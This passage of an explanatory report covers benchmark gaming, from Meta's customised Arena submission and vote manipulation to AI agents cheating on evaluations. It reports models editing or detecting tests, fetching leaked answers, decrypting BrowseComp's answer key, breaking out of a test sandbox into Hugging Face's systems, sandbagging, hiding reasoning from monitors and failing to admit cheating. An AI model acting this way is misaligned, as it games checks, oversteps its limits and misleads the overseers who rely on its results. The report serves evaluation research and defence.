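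Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and described the one it submitted to Arena as a chat-optimised version that also performed well on the leaderboard. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to early problems in the services running the models. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, though The Verge notes that the submission did not explicitly break the rules.

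When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His account supports the charge that Meta substituted one model for another, which the company's own documents already show, but not the rumour about test sets.

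### Manipulating the votes

A crowd vote is also open to fraud. Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, so someone who wants to promote a model must first work out which answer came from it. The simplest way is to ask, "What is your name?" A developer could also train a model to give a recognisable reply to a secret phrase.

A small number of dishonest votes can affect a model's ranking. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 contests against opponents of equal strength, and someone adds 100 false wins. Its odds of winning rise from 1 to 1,600/1,500, which adds 400 × log₁₀(1,600/1,500), or about 11 points, to its score. In the experiment with identical copies, four models ranked between the copies, whose scores differed by 17 points.

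Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several defences. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that uses a language model to find questions meant to reveal a model's identity. The filter flagged just under 4% of votes, most of them probably from curious visitors. Arena also limits how often it counts the most repeated questions, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These numbers don't measure how many false votes got through. A manipulator who recognises a model by its style and sometimes votes against it would be harder to detect.

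### Harnesses that help too much

A harness can give a model hints, such as the choice of files that helped Claude 2 on SWE-bench. It may also leave the answer where the model can read it, for example in a file of expected results. An AI coding tool that writes a harness for a developer may build in this kind of shortcut without anyone asking for it or noticing.

In many cases, it is less clear whether a developer has gamed the test. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) recounts that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. The difference came from OpenAI's changes to the test setup. Reiter calls this gaming but concedes that the changes might be justified. A company that sells a model together with its own coding software has a good reason to test the two together. But the result doesn't show that its model is better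 than a rival model tested with the standard setup.

Even the rule for reading a model's answers can change its score. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, at first rejected some multiple-choice answers from Meta's Llama 4 models because they began "The best answer is". After it began to accept this wording, Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's combined index rose from 36 to 43, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. This correction was legitimate, but a developer that looks only for faults that hurt its own model will inflate its results.

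### Choosing what to report

Developers can give a misleading impression with accurate scores by reporting only the benchmarks on which their model wins. Suppose two models are equally good and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten independent benchmarks. Each model has about a 95% chance of winning at least three, which its developer can then publish as a table showing only wins. Cheng et al. (2025), in *Position*, name selective reporting by developers, along with contamination, among the main faults of current AI evaluation.

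Developers also choose the settings used in their comparisons. A model usually does better when it can use more computation on a question, so a company can favor its own model by testing it at the highest setting and a rival's at the default. It can also report the best of several attempts for one model and a single attempt for another. Arena's leaderboards now label many entries with the effort setting, such as "High" or "Max", and some with the harness, which helps readers see when the conditions differ.

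### Where tuning ends and gaming begins

One reasonable test for gaming is whether the people who rely on a score get the improvement it implies. If a company trains a model to solve mathematics problems and releases that model to customers, the improvement is real, even if the company was prompted by a benchmark. Customers don't get that improvement if the score came from memorised answers, a hint in the test harness or a model that nobody else can use. By this test the Llama 4 submission was gaming, even though Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement.

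Private testing is harder to classify. Choosing the best of 27 variants is ordinary product development if the company releases that variant and measures it again with new votes. It becomes gaming when the company publishes the winning score as if it came from a single attempt, because part of that score is luck. Disclosure helps only if it is prominent enough to change how readers interpret the number. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison told The Verge that the second-place ranking had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print.

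### What Arena changed, and whether it worked

Arena has since closed the gap in its rules that Meta used. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to publicly available models and those whose developers have publicly promised a release within two weeks. These developers must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the released one differs. The April policy still let providers choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, but the later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* omits that permission.

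Arena has adopted fewer of the proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*:

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results to the provider privately, and the provider may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
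| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire older or outperformed models, with no quota by type |
| Show voters the models whose scores are most uncertain | Arena usually gives public models equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list |

The last proposal responded to a finding that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters while officially listing only 47 as retired. Removing models also affects how the remaining ones rank. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of questions gradually changed, removing one halfway through altered the ranking of the others. Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to contests between models that appear often, which corrects for unequal numbers of votes but can't show how a retired model would have done on newer questions.

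Arena's main remedy for private testing is a "preliminary" tag, which it introduced in September 2025. A model that Arena tested anonymously before release keeps the tag until it receives enough new votes. Those votes reduce the effect of luck. If the best of 27 variants starts with 1,000 votes and a score that luck has raised by 22 points, another 2,000 votes will reduce the expected excess to about 7 points. But the high score is public at launch, when it attracts the most attention, and the other 26 variants' scores stay private. Willison had objected to Arena's first response on similar grounds, arguing that the system encourages companies to pick the winner and hides useful information about their failures.

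The changes have made it harder to submit one model and release another, but a company can still choose among private variants. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely moved, which could mean that vote manipulation was rare or that the filters missed it.

Arena has also added measures that don't depend on votes, but these had faults too. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals from their work. One signal, "steerability", measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Because a model could earn credit only after making a mistake, models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it, and a model that was right the first time earned none. In September Arena changed the formula to count every response it could judge. In October it fixed a similar fault in its score for recovering from failed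 commands, where models whose commands never failed had earned no credit.

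## How do AI models game their own tests?

An AI model can raise its own score during a test, even if its developer has done nothing improper. The problem grew when evaluators began to test models as agents, with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The tools that let an agent fix software may also let it look up someone else's fix or change the program that checks its work.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models, sort these cases into two categories. In "solution contamination", a model finds information during the test that gives away the answer. This can happen even with questions newer than the model, so keeping a test out of the training data doesn't prevent it. In "grader gaming", a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the intended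 task.

### Cheating in CAISI's own tests

Hamin and Edelman used language models to search the transcripts of CAISI's past tests, and people then checked every successful case. The search may have missed some, so the rates are minimums:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
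| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that the tests would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of security puzzles in which the model must find a secret string called a flag. In CVE-Bench, the model must exploit a particular known weakness in a server.

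The percentages cover all the models together, which hides differences between them. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all five cases of successful grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Its rate was therefore 1%, compared with 0.2% across all five models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the gaming had more to do with flaws in those tasks than with any one model.

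Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Several models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which achieved nothing because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

CAISI published these results in December 2025, and later audits of other benchmarks have found much higher rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, by the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor judged that a Claude model had retrieved a known solution in most of its successes on the benchmark.

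### Breaking a rule or spoiling a measurement

CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that a score becomes invalid when the model succeeds in a way the evaluator did not intend, whatever the model "meant" to do. The agency doesn't try to decide whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests advanced models, looks at the model's actions instead. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the scope of the task or against its rules, and adds that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

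A model can therefore break the rules without affecting its score, as the models that edited the SWE-bench tests did. It can also get a meaningless score while following every rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required an agent to construct an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted the best solution, which was already public, apparently without any search of its own, and received full marks. The score showed only that the agent could reproduce a known answer.

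Shao and colleagues propose three conditions for calling a score misleading: the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. They measure the damage as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. An agent that reads a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has a gap of zero. The team audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and reported gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 in the cases where it could compare the two scores. Those are the cases with a working shortcut, so the gaps don't show how inflated a typical benchmark score is.

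The loss of validity matters to someone deciding whether to keep a metric, but a company deciding whether to give a model access to its systems has more reason to care about the model's attempts to game the test, including failed ones.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Evaluators usually have to read transcripts to find out whether a model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. It takes coding tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so a test might require 3 from a function that should return 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result.

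A language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered test that the original human fix or an empty patch could pass. They told the models not to edit the tests, and to follow the written instructions if the two conflicted, so a model that obeyed should score 0%. The models could still read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten attempts.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks by cheating. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated its way to a 54% pass rate, Claude Opus 4.1 to 50% and o3 to 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

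The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when a test ran it. Making the test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero for all the models, but it also made them do worse on ordinary, solvable tasks.

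We can't use these rates to estimate how inflated ordinary SWE-bench scores are, because most ordinary tasks can be solved honestly. However, models faced much the same situation on the tasks in the original SWE-bench that were accidentally unsolvable.

### Does it help to ask a model not to cheat?

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published an experiment that gave a model the same task with different instructions. Rogero reproduces the results. With the original instructions, reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. The rate was also 70% when the model was told that medical researchers would rely on the work and asked not to take shortcuts. When it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

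If METR ran each version about 20 times, as the round percentages suggest, chance could explain these differences, but no wording brought the rate anywhere near zero. More recently, *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs across seven agents. Instructions that stressed the validity of the result lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid.

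Zhong and colleagues found that instructions can matter much more. The loosest version told the model to pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop if a test was wrong and explain the problem. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, and o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

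On those harder tasks, letting models end a task by flagging it for a human worked better than just asking them not to cheat. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. One plausible explanation is that a model told only not to cheat has no acceptable way to finish a task it can't solve. The option to stop slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

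Some instructions are unclear. CAISI's CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up "any additional information", although CAISI considered it reasonable for a model to download the target software's source code. The prompt also did not say that the model must use the specified vulnerability. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes new rules that allow the download, forbid looking up details of the vulnerability, and count crashing the server by other means as failure. CAISI recommends enforcing such rules, because otherwise a model that ignores them has an advantage over one that follows them.

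### Flaws in the tests and how to repair them

Benchmark designers can also look for loopholes before a model finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that does this. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for flaws, and then tries to get the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. It is limited to the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

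The team based the search on eight kinds of flaw that had appeared in earlier incidents. Each has a fairly direct repair:

| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader where the agent can't reach it |
| The answers come with the test | Remove answer files and any later history of the code |
| The grader runs code or commands from the submission | Treat submissions as data, or run them in isolation |
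| A submission can contain instructions to an AI judge | Separate the submission clearly from the judge's own instructions |
| The grader only looks for certain words | Require a fixed format and compare the whole answer |
| The scoring logic gives credit for unfinished work | Confirm that empty and wrong submissions fail |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered | Recompute the results independently |
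| The agent has more access than the task requires | Restrict internet use and file permissions |

Models have already exploited the second flaw. IQuest-Coder-V1's developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's recorded history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

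BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. A high score alone therefore cannot rule out cheating. The published scores on those benchmarks are not necessarily false, though, because most models may never try the exploits.

The team then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The first repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. Its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of repair and attack, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of the four, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

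These four already had safer designs. On others, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the grader depended on an environment that the agent could change, and small repairs did not fix that. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a stronger model might still find one.

Even simple repairs can make a large difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had both an honest solution and tempting shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to extract records from a large log file but could find a list of the answers in a folder meant for the grader. Making the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing that folder, reduced cheating by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without lowering the models' success rate.

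Fixing a test can also make it less realistic. Programmers normally use the internet, but CAISI now runs its coding tests offline because the risk of models finding answers online outweighs the benefit of internet access. Its cybersecurity tests still let models install software and visit approved websites.

### Searching for the answer key

In March 2026 Anthropic reported a more elaborate case of solution contamination, involving BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model ran hundreds of searches on one question before inferring that the question might come from a benchmark. It then went through the benchmarks it could name, identified BrowseComp, found an encrypted copy of the answers online and decrypted it. This worked on two questions.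 The model tried the same approach on 16 others but ran into technical obstacles.

Anthropic did not classify this as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. After improving its detection, Anthropic found a total of 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had answered by unintended means. It blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The case matters more as a warning that encrypting the answers does not protect them enough if the key is also public.

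In a far more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to look up answers as one of the main causes.

### The UK study

AISI's study, also from July 2026, examined cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which models must find a flag in a simulated computer system. An AI monitor read the transcripts and marked attempts to cheat, successful or not. Each of five models had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude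 Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

If the 475 runs per model are independent, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models but is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats all the rates as minimums.

In one case, a configuration error by AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. As in *ImpossibleBench*, a task with no honest solution led to extreme persistence.

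AISI also tested two easy ways to detect cheating. The first was to ask the model afterwards, but models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, because they often described the action as allowed. The second was to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

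AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in those results. AI monitors can help, but they are less reliable on complicated tasks. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

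### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor found the same general pattern, except in OpenAI's GPT models. On SpecBench, another benchmark of coding agents, more capable models did less reward hacking. AISI found no clear trend. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

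The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. AISI counted attempts to cheat, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheats, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. This difference could matter because cheating successfully can take skill. Of the models CAISI tested, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable ones, managed to find Cybench answers online. Greater ability can also reduce cheating, because a model that can solve a task has less need for a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* can't show this effect because its tasks have no honest solution.

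Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A low cheating rate on an easy benchmark may therefore not carry over to a harder replacement.

Training seems to matter as well. Thaman compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. AISI likewise attributes much of the variation between models to training methods, including efforts to make models follow their developers' intentions.

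### When a model recognises the test

Claude Opus 4.6 found the BrowseComp answers only after it recognised that it was being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort a score even if the model never looks for the answers.

A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, so recognising a test of ability can raise its score only by helping it cheat. Tests of behaviour lack this protection because they are meant to show what a model would do in a real situation, such as when it has an opportunity to blackmail someone. If the model behaves well because it recognises the scenario as a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness with software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

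A model could also deliberately do badly on an ability test where a low score is desirable, such as a test of dangerous skills. This is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes experiments in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. The model was able to sandbag without detection, but the experiments don't show that it does so without being pushed.

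Evaluation awareness has already led a developer to withhold results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which omits the full results of a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised the scenarios at other times without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

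Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that this kind of awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural safety tests. Anthropic tested the effect in Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the model's system card, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but that there was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look more resistant to misuse than it was, though altering a model's internal activity can also change its behaviour in other ways.

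OpenAI also measures a broader habit, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than GPT-5.5. The GPT-6 Astra card adds a narrower category, "oversight gaming", for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. Both measures depend on what the model writes down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a lower count could mean that the model metagames less or only that it writes about it less.

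Some of the most encouraging results are hard to interpret because models may recognise that they are being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement could be real, or GPT-6 Astra could be better at recognising this kind of test. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation measures different behaviour, but it is probably harder to recognise as a test, and it shows a smaller improvement. The system card cautions that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

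## When is a metric compromised enough to retire?

The field has no agreed score or error rate at which evaluators should give up a metric. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist instead. They reviewed research on flawed benchmarks and list seven reasons to stop using one, either in part or altogether:

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Repair or full retirement |
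|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Top scores are near the ceiling, so further gains carry little information | Left open |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked test data | Repair, by removing leaked items or varying the questions |
| Statistical bias | A lopsided mix of answers rewards a crude strategy | Repair, by rebalancing the test |
| Annotation errors | The answer key is wrong | Repair if the errors are few, retirement of a part or the whole if they are many |
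| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or AI has solved it | Usually full retirement |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies the work in a way that no longer fits how people use AI | Usually full retirement |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Left open, though a repair can update an outdated definition |

Evaluators can correct bad data, but better data won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. For example, if 95% of the cases in a fault-detection test are normal, a model that always answers "normal" scores 95%, and adding more faulty cases solves the problem. The "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one fact in a long text and asks the model to find it, is harder to fix because real applications often require a model to find several facts and reason about them.

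San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They compare their criteria to case law, in which precedent and experience gradually settle what counts as serious enough. Until those precedents exist, two evaluators can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. One review they cite found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. An error limit of 10% would keep MMLU but drop its virology questions, while a limit of 5% would drop both.

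Faulty questions can also hide saturation. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest honest score on MMLU at about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of the questions are faulty. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. If it lost credit on every faulty question, those questions made up about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

### How common is saturation?

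*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks and compares it with 14 of their properties, such as age, size and whether the test data are public. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable at a lower level, the paper calls this stagnation, and a later advance in AI may make the benchmark useful again. Human performance is not part of the definition of saturation, because models can surpass it and still differ from one another.

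The team calculates a saturation index between 0 and 1 from the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

Index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

SE is the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores. The team divided by √n instead of the usual n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

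The index depends heavily on the choice of √n. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%. The index is 0.77, which counts as highly saturated. Replacing √n with n lowers the index to 0.003, in the lowest of the team's five bands, because chance alone would rarely produce a five-point gap on 500 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same band, but the order of the 60 changed little. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

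Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula automatically gives them a lower index, but also because having more questions makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models.

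### Do hidden tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time.

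Saturation is also a poor way to judge whether keeping a test secret works, because the main purpose of secrecy is to stop models from memorising the test. A hidden test will still saturate if models really get better at the task, and its high scores will be genuine. A leaked test may continue to separate models for years while measuring how much of it each has memorised. Private tests could therefore saturate just as quickly as public ones and still be more trustworthy until then.

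Keeping the questions secret may not be enough, though. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published the topic of every task behind its best-known chart. Only 14 of those tasks were the length that mattered for the leading models of 2025. A company could have raised its result by training on those topics, perhaps without intending to.

The evidence for expert curation is also tentative. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and several, including the abstract puzzle set ARC-AGI, were unsaturated when the team gathered its data. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and experts may simply write harder questions.

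### The time horizon

None of the seven criteria covers a model that cheats during the test. In June 2026, such cheating undermined the "time horizon", the measure behind METR's chart. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

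p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR compares its times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and the horizon varies greatly with the kind of work. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

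### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
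|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The same transcripts can give very different success rates depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts, and 83% if cheating counts as success.

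When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overestimates the model if it couldn't. If reviewers catch every case of cheating, the model's honest ability must lie between the two results, but for GPT-5.6 Sol those results differ by a factor of more than 20.

Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. In Thaman's experiments, models cheated more on harder tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, most of the discarded attempts would have been failures, and the 71-hour estimate is too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains why the confidence interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

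METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. All of them depended on how well it had detected the cheating, and METR noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The highest figure was also far outside the range the tasks could measure. The model's rank was uncertain too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, whereas 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both.

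METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence that a particular model hasn't departed from it.

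An AI-generated news item by Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4's time horizon as 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with exploits counted. If those figures are correct, counting the exploits roughly doubled GPT-5.4's result but multiplied its successor's more than twentyfold.

### Running out of long tasks

METR would have had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol even if the model had never cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so one faulty or exploited task can change the success rate on these tasks by 20 percentage points.

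In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of them. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, just after an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

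Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, thought it premature to call the measure broken. He pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks were too easy only by the standard of 50% success, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. Raising the standard would be an easy repair, and would make the measure more useful to anyone who needs reliable software. But an 80% standard would not have lasted long. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so if horizons double every four months, the best models would reach 16 hours in about eight months. Standards higher than that are vulnerable to faulty tasks. If faults make 6% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model can't reach 95%. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks and be more sensitive to broken ones.

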